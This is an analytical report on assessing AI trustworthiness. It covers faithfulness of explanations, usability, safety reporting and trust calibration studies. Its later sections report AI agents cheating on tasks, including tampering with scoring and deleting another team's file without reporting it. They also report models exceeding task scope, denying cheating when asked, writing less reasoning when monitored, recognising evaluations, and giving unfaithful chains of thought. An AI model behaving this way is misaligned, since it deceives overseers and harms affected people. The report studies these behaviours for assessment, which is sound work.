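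### Why an explanation may not show how the model reached its answer

When researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described the method taught at school, adding the digits and carrying the one. Its internal activity showed that it had instead combined ordinary calculation with a kind of lookup table for sums of "something near 36" and "something near 60". *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses this as an example of an unfaithful explanation. It defines a faithful explanation as one that identifies all the causally important factors behind an answer and correctly describes how they relate, though it doesn't have to list every calculation.

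Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, called a chain of thought. This text can influence the answer, because the model continues from what it has already written, but it can also omit the factor that influenced the answer most. In one test, researchers added a hint to the question suggesting an answer. Models usually adopted that answer and wrote a justification for it, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Barez and colleagues note a criticism that such tests can overstate the problem. Still, an analyst who writes "the half-life is about 30 years, isn't it?" has reason to be wary if the model then derives a figure of 30 years.

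In other cases the written steps contain an error but the answer is still right. A model may calculate the long side of a triangle as 16, then use the correct value of 13 in the next step without mentioning the change. A careful reader can spot this from the text alone. A hidden shortcut like the one for 36 + 59 is harder to detect, because the written method is coherent and gives the right answer.

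### Recent findings on written reasoning

How much a model's answer depends on its written steps varies between models and tasks. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested 16 leading models and found that, in most general-purpose models, fewer than 18% of the steps were necessary to reach the answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was trained to reason at length, needed 54% of its steps on school mathematics problems. An unnecessary step isn't always false, since a model may have several ways to reach an easy answer.

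Difficulty seems to be part of the explanation, as the title of *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) indicates. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well, and that models sometimes keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. The reasoning may therefore be more informative for a long calculation than for a half-life the model recalls. Even on hard problems, it may be incomplete. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) found that some leading models can do part of their reasoning without writing it down.

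The strongest evidence in favour of explanations comes from Mayne and colleagues. They asked 18 models to make and explain decisions about short profiles, such as whether a patient had heart disease. Five other models then predicted each model's decision on a real case that differed in one or two details. The explanations improved these predictions, with a normalised gain of 0.11 to 0.37. They also helped more than explanations other models wrote for the same decisions, which suggests that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack.

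However, 5% to 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve and explained that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved.

The gains may not extend to less structured work. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) studied unusual behaviour and mistakes in response to open-ended requests. There, ordinary explanations didn't help other models predict what the system would do. Explanations from models specially trained to explain themselves helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they were specific, confident and often wrong. The analyst's questions probably fall somewhere between the two studies, so neither result settles how useful explanations would be to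 her.

Many researchers treat a model's written reasoning as if it were reliable. Barez and colleagues estimate that 21.7% of 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought depended on it to show how a model worked, including 14 of 35 papers on medical AI. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) that developers test how clear and faithful their models' reasoning is and publish the results in model cards where appropriate. Without such a test, an assessor shouldn't count fluent reasoning towards level 3 or 4 for transparency.

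### Explanations of right and wrong medical advice

A system's explanations might help users make better decisions even if users can't learn from them how the system works. Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, tested this with 257 medical students in China. Each student chose between five drugs in each of 15 cases, for a total of 3,855 decisions. GPT-4o provided the advice and was right about 73% of the time. In a preliminary test, the students were right about 62% of the time on their own.

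Students divided 100 percentage points between the five drugs, saw the advice, then revised their figures. Some saw only the recommendation, while others also saw the medical reasoning for it. "Accuracy" here means the average probability that students gave to the right drug.

| Cases | Without explanation | With explanation | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 87.4% | 93.7% | +6.3 |
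| AI wrong | 14.3% | 9.4% | −4.9 |
| AI right, student wrong at first | 74.6% | 88.4% | about +14 |
| AI wrong, student right at first | 35.7% | 21.3% | about −14 |

The explanations helped by about 3.3 points on average (0.73 × 6.3 − 0.27 × 4.9). If both effects stayed the same size, explanations would help on average whenever the AI was right more than about 44% of the time. But they didn't help students tell right advice from wrong. Students revised their figures further when they saw an explanation, and the increase was larger for wrong advice. The last row is particularly worrying because a human check could have caught the error in those cases.

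Khanna and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4o's ability to write equally convincing reasons for right and wrong recommendations. When the advice came with an explanation, the students updated their figures as if it were 88% accurate when it was right and 79% accurate when it was wrong. Explanations caused only part of that overestimate, since the percentages without them were 84% and 76%.

Half the students saw the AI's top two choices with probabilities, such as 70% for one drug and 30% for another, and the other half saw a single recommendation. Khanna and colleagues had expected the probabilities to protect students from misleading explanations. But when the AI was wrong, explanations lowered accuracy by 6.6 percentage points for students who saw probabilities and by 3.1 for those who didn't. Khanna and colleagues conclude that probabilities made the harm worse, but the difference between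 the two drops is barely larger than its standard error. Even with the misleading explanations, students who saw probabilities chose the right drug more often (11.6% against 7.3%), because their accuracy without explanations was higher.

The results of this experiment show that an assessor can't assume a system will be safer because it explains its answers. They aren't evidence that better mental models are harmful, because the explanations gave medical reasons for a prescription and didn't describe how GPT-4o works or which cases it tends to get wrong.

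### A digital assistant for nuclear inspectors

Sandia tested explanations and confidence in a setting closer to the nonproliferation analyst's. International inspectors put seals on containers of nuclear material to show whether anyone has opened them. In *Trust Factors in Voice User Interfaces for International Nuclear Safeguards Inspectors*, Coram, Divis and colleagues (2024) simulated a voice assistant that told people whether a seal showed signs of tampering. The participants were members of the public, 237 in a study of explanations and 158 in a study of confidence.

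Each participant examined 75 seals and decided whether to replace each one. The assistant was right about tampering 80% of the time, and it sometimes read out the wrong seal number. When it reported tampering, some participants in the first study also heard where the marks were, such as "on the front lower left". Some in the second study heard its confidence level, such as "70%".

Participants accepted about a third of the assistant's errors about tampering. Those who heard a confidence level accepted fewer, although their ratings of trust didn't change significantly. Those who heard a location gave slightly higher ratings of trust. In *Trust in a Safeguards Voice User Interface*, a companion presentation, Gastelum, Divis and colleagues (2024) observe that explanations can build trust without affecting performance. Participants tended to underestimate the assistant's reliability, so the higher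 ratings may reflect a level of trust slightly closer to its actual reliability, but not a better ability to tell right reports from wrong ones.

More precise information, such as "64.9%" instead of "medium confidence", had no significant advantage. Participants who heard either kind of information were also more likely to miss a wrong seal number. The extra detail seems to have drawn their attention to tampering and away from checking the number.

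These participants could look at the seal before deciding, but a medical student who doesn't know which drug is right has nothing comparable to look at. Confidence information may therefore help most when users can quickly check the answers it marks as doubtful.

### Levels of usability

Following the international standard ISO 9241-11, Steinmetz and colleagues define usability as the extent to which specified users can achieve specified goals "with effectiveness, efficiency, and satisfaction in a specified context of use". For the analyst, effectiveness could mean reaching the right judgement about a report, efficiency the time it takes, and satisfaction how she feels about the system.

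| Level | Interface | Training, documentation and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None, or one for developers only | No requirement |
| 2 | Has basic usability features and meets some of the users' needs | Some training or documentation exists |
| 3 | Has been through established usability tests, and developers have acted on the results | Training and documentation are comprehensive, and developers collect and consider feedback |
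| 4 | Intuitive, adaptive and tailored to the individual user | Training and documentation focus on the user's task, and developers have a way to keep improving the system |

The level 3 criterion for the interface comes from the scale's main table. The accompanying text is less strict, and ChatGPT's score of 3 is defensible under it. An assessor should use the table's version, because a claim that an interface is ready for testing doesn't show that anyone can use it.

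Level 1 also fits the ISO definition poorly. A tool that requires Python may be efficient and pleasant for a seismologist who writes Python every day, yet it scores 1 because its interface is for developers. Under the ISO definition, the assessor would have to identify the specified users before calling the interface poor.

### Usability tests

In a typical test, intended users try to complete realistic tasks while an observer records their errors, completion times and requests for help. Testers also look at how intuitive the system is and how easily people learn it and remember how to use it. They often ask participants to think aloud, which can reveal misunderstandings even when they complete the task.

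*Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* (Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2025) used this approach with psychologists at a Danish online clinic. The psychologists worked through invented patient records and talked about what they saw. They found the system easier to interpret when it presented explanations in a familiar clinical format, and plots of its uncertainty supported their trust. The interviews can show what made the psychologists trust the system, but not whether that trust was justified.

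Usability tests don't need many people to find common faults. If a fault in the interface affects 30% of users, the chance that at least one of five participants encounters it is 1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83%. But five people are far too few to measure how often users follow wrong answers, so a system can pass a good usability test without anyone knowing whether it leads to over-reliance.

### Training and documentation

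The TCMM counts training and documentation towards usability, but they also affect transparency, because users form much of their first mental model of the system from them. Google PAIR's *Explainability + Trust*, a chapter of design guidance, recommends clearly explaining a system's capabilities and limits to users so that they know when to trust it. A manual that explains every button but omits the system's weakness on rare reactors would help the analyst operate the system but not decide which answers to accept.

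The TCMM requires comprehensive documentation at level 3, but people may be less likely to read a longer manual. An assessor could give several analysts the manual and ask them to predict how the system will do on ten questions, some of them about rare reactors. This would test both the documentation and the analysts' mental model of the system.

A good interface can also remove the need for training, which Steinmetz and colleagues count as a benefit of usability. It usually is, but someone who can start using a chatbot in ten seconds may never see the page that lists its limits. The developer can compensate by showing the relevant limit beside the answer, for example when the analyst asks about a rare reactor.

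### Whether a pleasant interface works against calibration

Some people might object to counting usability as part of trustworthiness, because a fluent, pleasant system may win trust whatever the quality of its answers. A developer could then raise the system's usability score and make over-reliance worse. The framework behind the TCMM gives this objection some support, since in it usability improves the user's experience and a better experience increases trust, even if the system is no more accurate.

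The medical students' response to fluent explanations fits this account, as do the results of *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026), which tested written explanations of a forecasting model. Accuracy in predicting the model's behaviour rose from 53% to 58% with the explanations, a difference that could be chance, and confidence in wrong predictions stayed very high. Both studies support the objection only indirectly, because neither compared a pleasant interface with an unpleasant one.

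The main reply is that poor interfaces also cause errors. Users misread units, overlook warnings and copy the wrong line. An unpleasant system might make the analyst more cautious, but, like a general warning, it would make her cautious about right answers as well as wrong ones.

An interface can also determine whether she benefits from information the system already has. With the invented system whose confidence figures mark 20 of its 100 answers as doubtful, she finishes with 88 correct answers if she sees every figure and 80 if she sees none. If the figures are in a menu and she notices only half the doubtful answers, she gets 84.

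The objection is therefore much stronger against satisfaction than against effectiveness. An analyst who quickly gets a wrong half-life and is satisfied with it still hasn't achieved her goal. A usability test will miss this if the observer marks a task complete as soon as the analyst copies an answer into her briefing, or if the system happens to be right throughout the test.

To test whether an interface helps users tell right answers from wrong ones, an assessor could include known errors and record how often users accept each kind of answer. With more participants, the assessor could also give some a plainer version of the interface. If the polished version raised acceptance of right and wrong answers equally, then even if people liked it, it would have increased trust without improving calibration.

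## Reporting safety and security

A system is safe if it doesn't cause harm, and secure if others can't harm it or access the data it holds. For example, a chatbot is unsafe if it helps someone commit a crime, and insecure if its operator lets outsiders read users' questions. One event can be a failure of both, as when an attacker hides instructions in a document and the system follows them and deletes a user's files.

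The TCMM scores the two together, although some tasks depend much more on one than on the other.

### Levels of safety and security

At level 1, nobody has formally considered either. The higher levels cover four things.

| | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrails against misuse | Some exist | They stop direct and indirect attempts, and red teams have tested them | They stop even sophisticated attempts, and red teams have tested them |
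| Defences against attack | They exist, but the user can't verify them | Trusted parties run some of them | Trusted parties manage all known threats and deal with new ones |
| The user's questions and the answers | Third parties can see them | Only trusted parties can see them | Close control of access |
| Training data | No requirement | The user knows the sources | Controlled datasets |

Guardrails range from general warnings to outright blocks, and they can be too strict. A nonproliferation analyst's questions about enrichment may look much like those of someone who wants to misuse the answers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its models Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 acknowledges that Fable's filters for risky fields such as cybersecurity still block some harmless uses, which Anthropic accepted for a wider safety margin. The TCMM credits strong guardrails but does not penalize needless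 refusals, so an assessor should also report how often the system refuses legitimate questions on the target task.

"Tested through red teaming" could mean an afternoon's work by two employees or months of attacks by thousands of strangers. The security startup Gray Swan runs public competitions in which people try to get past models' safeguards. According to its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, attackers in the November 2026 competition succeeded in 0.3% of attempts against the most resistant model and 11.4% against the least resistant. Even at the 0.3% rate, an attacker who made 500 independent attempts would have about a 78% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, but a report should still give the number of attempts and the success rate.

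Level 2 in the row on questions and answers is odd because it describes a weakness rather than an achievement. A seismologist can run PhaseNet on her own computer, where no third party sees her data, but PhaseNet still scored 1 because of its other weaknesses.

Training data matters to security because an attacker can plant false or harmful examples in it. If the developer names the data's sources, the analyst learns where such examples could have come from, but not whether the data contains any.

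The word "trusted" is a problem in a scale meant to help people decide how much to trust a system. An agency that already trusts the developer can rate the system at a higher level, then cite that level as a reason to trust it. To avoid this, the assessor should write down why each party counts as trusted.

Level 4 also has conflicting requirements. Steinmetz and colleagues write that at this level "the user has virtually total control over the system". The guardrails must also stop sophisticated misuse, but a user with total control can usually remove them. An agency can resolve this by controlling the system itself and using the guardrails to restrain its staff. Giving users of a public chatbot this control would also give it to the people the guardrails are meant to stop.

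### Why users can hardly check this dimension

The analyst can look up the half-lives the system gives her and, after some months, estimate how often it gets them wrong. She has no similar way to find out whether someone has copied her questions. A system that answers ordinary questions reliably may also fail at the first serious attack.

The developer's test results would help, but many are private, sometimes for good reasons. Attackers could use a published attack that still works. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that they stay out of models' training data. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), a public assessment of the dangers from its models, is redacted. But secrecy can also hide a bad result or a weak test, and a reader can't tell whether it does. A developer could reduce the problem by publishing the kinds of attack, the number of attempts and the success rate, while showing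 the attacks only to an outside auditor.

A clean record is weak evidence too. Suppose the analyst has used a system 300 times without noticing a leak. If 1% of uses caused a leak she would notice, she would still have about a 5% chance of seeing none (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so she can't confidently rule out a rate of noticeable leaks just under 1%. If only one leak in ten is noticeable, she can't confidently rule out a total leak rate of nearly 10%.

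Even developers, who have the logs, can miss incidents. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a search of roughly 141,000 test records for cases in which the company's models had broken into real outside systems. Anthropic found three, but it had missed a set of records that contained a fourth, from January 2026. It then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. The second search is much better evidence than the first, but a user who read only the first announcement couldn't have known how much it left out.

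Public collections of incidents can give an assessor ideas about what to test, but they don't show how often a system fails. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* lists 3,607 user reports of AI agents misbehaving and rates 121 of them as severe. An AI classifier sorted the reports, and nobody has verified the events. Nobody knows how many times people used the agents without incident either, so an assessor can't calculate a rate of misbehavior from the reports. A popular system could get more reports than an obscure one even if it were safer.

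### What a developer's system card tells the user

A system card is a long document that a developer publishes with a new model, and it contains much more about risk than a typical model card. In the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from a model acting against its developers' intentions as "low rather than very low". Anthropic attributes the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. Like a PCMM level, a rating can therefore change because people have learned something, even if the system is no worse.

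The rating does little to help an analyst decide whether to let the system handle her files, because it concerns catastrophes and "low" doesn't correspond to any particular probability. Anthropic also reports finding no evidence of a critical jailbreak, a very serious way around Fable's safeguards. That is useful to know, but how useful depends on how hard people looked for one.

The reader also has to check which version a result describes. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes two products that share the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. A single safety level for the model would therefore be wrong for at least one of the products.

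Some tests also use a set-up that ordinary users never get. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) discusses a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in which Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of its task in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. The testers had switched off the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general release models. The result is important evidence about how the model behaves when given a hacking exercise and internet access, but it doesn't mean that a fifth of an analyst's sessions with Fable would go wrong.

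The card also isn't organised around the TCMM's criteria. On the launch page for version 5.2, data privacy has a separate heading from safety and alignment. To score the dimension, an assessor would probably have to combine the card with the privacy terms and the agency's contract.

### AILuminate's grades

MLCommons, an industry consortium, gives chatbots a grade instead. Its AILuminate benchmark sends a system thousands of prompts in 12 categories of hazard, such as violent crime, and counts the responses that violate its rules. Version 1.0, released in December 2024, has five grades. Four of them depend on how the system compares with a reference based on small open models. The last column assumes, for illustration, that the reference gives violating responses to 2% of prompts.

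| Grade | Violating responses | If the reference rate is 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Poor | More than 3 times the reference rate | Above 6% |
| Fair | 1.5 to 3 times the reference rate | 3% to 6% |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference rate | 1% to 3% |
| Very good | Less than half the reference rate | Below 1% |
| Excellent | Less than 0.1% of responses | Below 0.1% |

A buyer can compare two systems quickly this way if both were tested with the same version of the benchmark. But "good" here means about as safe as the reference, which may not be safe enough for a school. If MLCommons adopted a safer reference with a rate of 1%, a system that gave violating responses to 2% of prompts would fall from "good" to "fair" without having changed.

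"Excellent" is the only grade with a fixed threshold, a violation rate below 0.1%. An assessor would need about 3,000 responses from a system, with no violations, to be 95% confident that it met this threshold.

The grades cover only part of the TCMM's dimension because they describe how a system responds to hazardous prompts. A chatbot could earn "excellent" even if its operator stored every conversation on an unprotected server.

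### The Frontier Hazard Tracker

Most public safety data comes from developers' own tests, as InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) points out. Gray Swan launched a tracker in December 2026 to publish independent results in one place. The tracker has 17 benchmarks, including one for reward hacking, which means cheating to complete a task or get a high score.

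*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test for cheating by AI agents. Each model works as an agent in 25 scenarios across 11 software environments, and Gray Swan runs every variant of a scenario five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one case, an agent that was supposed to free up shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report it.

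Gray Swan has tested 20 models. These are eight of them.

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

### What a cheating rate does and doesn't tell a user

The gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large to attribute to chance, so someone who wants an agent for similar software tasks has a good reason to prefer GPT-6.2 Astra to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Brand is a poor guide, since Google's three models in the table range from 8.0% to 62.8%.

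Astra's 0.8% cheating rate is an average over 25 scenarios, so she can't conclude that it would cheat on 0.8% of her own tasks. Astra might cheat in 0.8% of runs in every scenario, or in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24. Gemini 4 Neon's 8.0% could mean that it always cheats in two scenarios and never in the others. As with accuracy, she needs the result for each scenario as well as the average.

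The rate also depends on the kind of task. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, July 2026) reports that AISI tested five models on cybersecurity tasks and caught all five cheating, and that most wouldn't admit it when asked.

How much cheating an audit finds also depends on how closely people look for it. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports an audit of 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. One earlier audit of such tasks found cheating in 0.3% of all logs, and another found it in 3.4% of successful runs. In the 2026 audit, 37.1% of successful runs involved cheating when the models had no instruction against it. The models passed 41.5% of tasks on average but solved only 26.1% honestly, so undetected cheating would also have inflated their performance figures.

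The cheating rate also fell from 33.0% to 8.5% when the instructions included a strict warning that listed forbidden behaviour and threatened failure. But the warnings increased cheating in four models. An assessor who wants to estimate the cheating rate in the analyst's work would therefore have to use the analyst's instructions as well as her tasks.

*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports the argument that such a model may be more dangerous when more is at stake. There is some evidence for this. In Anthropic research mentioned by InternetUA, models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways. A high cheating rate is therefore a reasonable warning even to someone whose tasks differ from Gray Swan's. A low rate is much weaker reassurance, because a model could be honest in small tasks and still fail in an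 untested situation.

The rate may hardly matter for the analyst who only asks questions about nuclear science, because a system that can't access her files has few ways to cheat. It would matter much more if she asked an agent to search an archive and certify that it had read every document.

### Models that recognise tests

Relying on any of these results means assuming that a model behaves in use roughly as it does in a test, and that assumption has become harder to defend. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) summarises its finding that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model acts as its developers intend.

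Other figures for test recognition are much lower, partly because they measure different things. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* cites about 29% for an earlier model, the share of transcripts in which it privately considered that it might be in a test. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic looked for signs inside the model that recognising a test had influenced a specific choice. It found them in 43% of its audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). A model can suspect a test and still act as it would have anyway, so the 96% doesn't mean that 96% of the results are false.

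When a model suspects that someone is watching, the size and direction of any change in its behaviour matter. It may behave better because of the suspicion. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*, reports an OpenAI finding that agents wrote down noticeably less of their reasoning when they knew that a monitor was reading it.

A model may also behave worse in a test because it thinks nothing there is real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the AISI incident in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also often went ahead in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad test behaviour as important evidence, and not to accept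 too readily a developer's excuse that the model knew it was in a test.

Experts can disagree about why a system's test results improved. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 when tested after the incident, but that Anthropic and AISI disagreed over whether this was because of better training or because the models recognized the test. Users benefit if the cause was training, but they may not if the models only recognized the test.

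When a model recognizes that it is being tested, the results could understate how often it misbehaves in ordinary use. Suppose an assessor runs a model 1,000 times and it misbehaves in 8 runs, or 0.8%. In 960 runs the model wrote that it suspected a test, and it misbehaved in 6 of those. It misbehaved in 2 of the other 40, or 5%. If the model rarely suspects a test in ordinary use, the 5% is the more relevant figure, but it comes from only 40 of the 1,000 runs, and its 95% interval is wide, from about 1% to 17%. The model may also have suspected a test in some of those 40 runs without writing it down.

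Developers can try to measure directly how recognising a test affects a model's behaviour. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signs of test recognition in some earlier models, one behaved slightly worse and another became more deceptive. Cheema argues that the system card for Mythos 5.2 gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of this effect, so readers don't know how far to adjust their confidence. They would want to see what Cheema calls evaluation invariance, meaning that a model behaves the same whether or not it believes it is being tested.

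### What level a safety claim deserves

Test recognition casts doubt on claims about the model's own behavior, such as "it does not delete files without permission". It doesn't weaken the parts of the dimension that don't depend on that behavior, such as a contract that bars the developer from reading the analyst's questions or a separate filter that blocks certain requests before they reach the model.

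The TCMM's criteria don't mention test recognition, so a system with strong guardrails and a good red-teaming record could meet the level 3 criterion for misuse even if the model recognised every test. The TCMM could sensibly hold claims about the model's own conduct at level 2 unless there is evidence that the conduct carries over to real use. That evidence could come from tests the model doesn't recognise, experiments that suppress recognition, or monitoring of real work. The Institute for Security and Technology similarly argues that testing before release is necessary but shouldn't be the main means of control, and favours releasing models in stages and monitoring them in use.

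Under this rule, a bad result should count more than a good one when the model recognised the test. The assessor learns little about unobserved behaviour from a good result, but a bad result shows something the model can do and sometimes does. She should lower the score for it unless she has strong evidence that the behaviour wouldn't happen in use.

A drawback of the rule is that it would keep nearly all current models at level 2, so the level would no longer separate a model that cheats in 0.8% of runs from one that cheats in 62.8%. To show the difference, the assessor can print the cheating rate beside the level, as with accuracy, and add the date, the version and how often the model suspected it was being tested.

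The user can also rely less on the claim by limiting what the agent can do. An analyst whose agent can read an archive but can't delete or send anything needs much less confidence in its behavior, though she still has to check its answers.

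## Experiments that tell people a system's accuracy and limits

The simplest trustworthiness report gives one accuracy figure. In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) tested such figures with 1,994 people who predicted whether speed daters would want to meet again. Participants made a prediction, saw a model's prediction and could then change their own. Everyone saw the same model predictions, but some read that the model's accuracy was 60% or 70% and others read 90% or 95%. People who read the higher figures switched to the model's answer more often. Halfway through, everyone learned that the model had been right on 80% of the cases so far. The stated figure then had much less effect, explaining 1.4% of the variation in switching, down from about 6% before the feedback.

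On a yes-or-no question, either the person or the model must be right whenever they disagree. The share of disagreements in which the person switches therefore combines Schemmer and colleagues' two ratios:

switch fraction = [n₁ × RAIR + n₂ × (1 − RSR)] ÷ (n₁ + n₂)

Here n₁ is the number of disagreements in which the model is right, and n₂ is the number in which the person is right. A higher stated accuracy could raise this fraction by making people accept more correct advice, more incorrect advice or both. The experiment shows that people respond to an accuracy figure, but not that the figure helps them decide which answers to accept.

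*Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) reports an experiment that told people where an AI system fails. The 225 participants each labelled 30 hotel reviews, satellite images or pictures of birds. Some had help from a simulated AI that they believed was 90% accurate. It was mostly wrong on 10 of the 30 items, and one group saw a warning on those items, for example that the AI was right only 20% of the time on that type of item. In the review and bird tasks, this group was more accurate than people without AI, but not significantly more than people who had the AI without the warnings. The warnings didn't change how much people said they trusted the AI.

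### Choosing from ten AI systems

Users often have to choose a system before they can decide whether to accept its answers. Erlei, Cau and colleagues studied this choice with 330 people in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?* (2026). Each person made ten decisions in each of three tasks: judging whether a skin image showed cancer, whether to approve a loan and whether a hotel review was genuine.

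In each round, participants could make a decision themselves or delegate it to one of ten simulated AI systems. They had to choose whether to delegate before seeing the system's answer, and they couldn't override it. They then learned whether the decision was right and earned 30 coins if it was. The pool of systems was new in each round.

Good systems were right 90% of the time and poor ones 15%. The pool contained three, six or nine poor systems, depending on the participant's group, and participants weren't told how many. Some saw only the systems' names. Others also saw an accuracy label of roughly 65% or 90%. A third group saw the label and a rating of the system's training data, which was enough to identify the good systems.

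Every good system had the higher accuracy label, but so did a third of the poor ones. Participants could therefore safely rule out any system with the lower label, but they couldn't be sure from the label alone that a system with the higher one was good. Erlei and colleagues meant the poor systems with the higher label to represent systems that do well in tests but fail in use because of flaws in their training data. This is an extreme version of a benchmark score that doesn't transfer to the target task.

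The table shows how often a delegated decision would be right, calculated from these rates. Based on earlier studies, Erlei and colleagues expected people to be right about 55% of the time on their own.

| Poor systems in the pool | System chosen at random | System with the higher label |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 67.5% | 80.6% |
| 6 of 10 | 45.0% | 65.0% |
| 9 of 10 | 22.5% | 33.8% |

A typical participant should always delegate when three systems are poor. When six are poor, she should delegate only if she can see the labels, and when nine are poor, only if she can also see the data ratings.

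People were much less decisive. Across the groups with and without labels, they delegated about 60% of decisions when three systems were poor, 48% when six were and 33% when nine were. The labels did not significantly change how often people delegated in any pool, even the middle one, where the labels should have moved a typical participant from never delegating to always delegating.

In all three pools, people who saw the labels delegated to poor systems less often. Over ten rounds, they earned about 36 more coins (roughly 1.2 extra right answers) when three systems were poor, and 24 more (roughly 0.8) when six were. With nine poor systems, the gain was 8 coins and could be due to chance. Erlei and colleagues suggest that ambiguous labels take more effort to use when poor systems are common. The higher label is also less informative in that pool, since three of the four systems that have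 it are poor.

They tested full disclosure with 30 people, and only in the pool with nine poor systems. These participants could identify the one good system in every round, and they almost never picked a poor one. But they delegated only 57.7% of their decisions to a system that was right 90% of the time. The other groups with this pool delegated less, but these participants still earned about 147 fewer coins on average than they would have by always delegating, which is equivalent to roughly five right answers out of 30.

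This is clear under-reliance, but its cause is uncertain. Erlei and colleagues suggest overconfidence, a wish to stay in control and lingering distrust of AI, but they tested none of these. People may also have become wary of the one good system because the other nine were so obviously bad. Testing full disclosure in a pool of mostly good systems would help to settle this.

The experiment gives the nonproliferation analyst some support for using a report to choose between systems, but less for using it to decide when to rely on one. An important difference is that she can read an answer before deciding whether to use it, while the participants had to accept an answer they hadn't seen.

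### Limits disclosed before use

Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, studied what people should learn about a single system before they use it. They recruited 418 people in the UK to evaluate an AI system that looks for melanoma, a skin cancer. Each person received one of five kinds of onboarding and then saw 15 cases, each with a melanoma score, a reliability score for that prediction and a map of the image regions that influenced the prediction.

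Participants rated each prediction from 0 to 100 on how much they trusted it, how trustworthy it was and how accurate it probably was. They didn't make any diagnoses themselves. The first two ratings were almost identical, so the researchers combined them. These are their statistical model's estimates of the average trust rating in each group.

| Onboarding | Trust rating |
|---|---|
| General introduction, no examples | 67 |
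| Two examples of confident predictions | 70 |
| Two examples of unconfident predictions | 71 |
| One example of each | 71 |
| One example of each, plus the system's limits | 73 |

The last group learned that rotating an image, blurring it or changing its brightness could greatly change the prediction for the same lesion. Yet this group's trust and estimates of accuracy were both about 6 points higher than those of the group without examples.

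Ventura and colleagues conclude that only disclosing the system's limits reliably affected calibration, and only in the case-by-case ratings. They found no reliable effect on a questionnaire about trust in the system as a whole after allowing for differences between participants, such as their general tendency to trust AI.

The evidence that learning about the limits caused the change is weak, because the group that learned about them also saw examples, which the comparison group did not. The fairest comparison is with the people who saw one example of each kind but heard nothing about limits. The difference in trust between those two groups was only about 2 points and could easily be chance. People may have given higher ratings simply because they had received more information.

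It's also unclear whether the higher ratings were better. To measure calibration, the researchers calculated how far each person's ratings were from six measures of the system's performance, such as its accuracy on the cases that person saw. The group that learned about limits differed from the group without examples on three of the six measures for trust and four for estimated accuracy. The paper's main text calls these differences inconsistent and doesn't report whether the ratings moved closer to the system's performance or further away.

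The cases people saw seemed to affect their calibration far more than the onboarding material they had read. Ventura and colleagues divided the cases into five sets of 15, each with a different mix of right and wrong predictions. On average, the set explained 31% of the variation in calibration for trust and 33% for estimated accuracy. Onboarding explained about another 3% for each.

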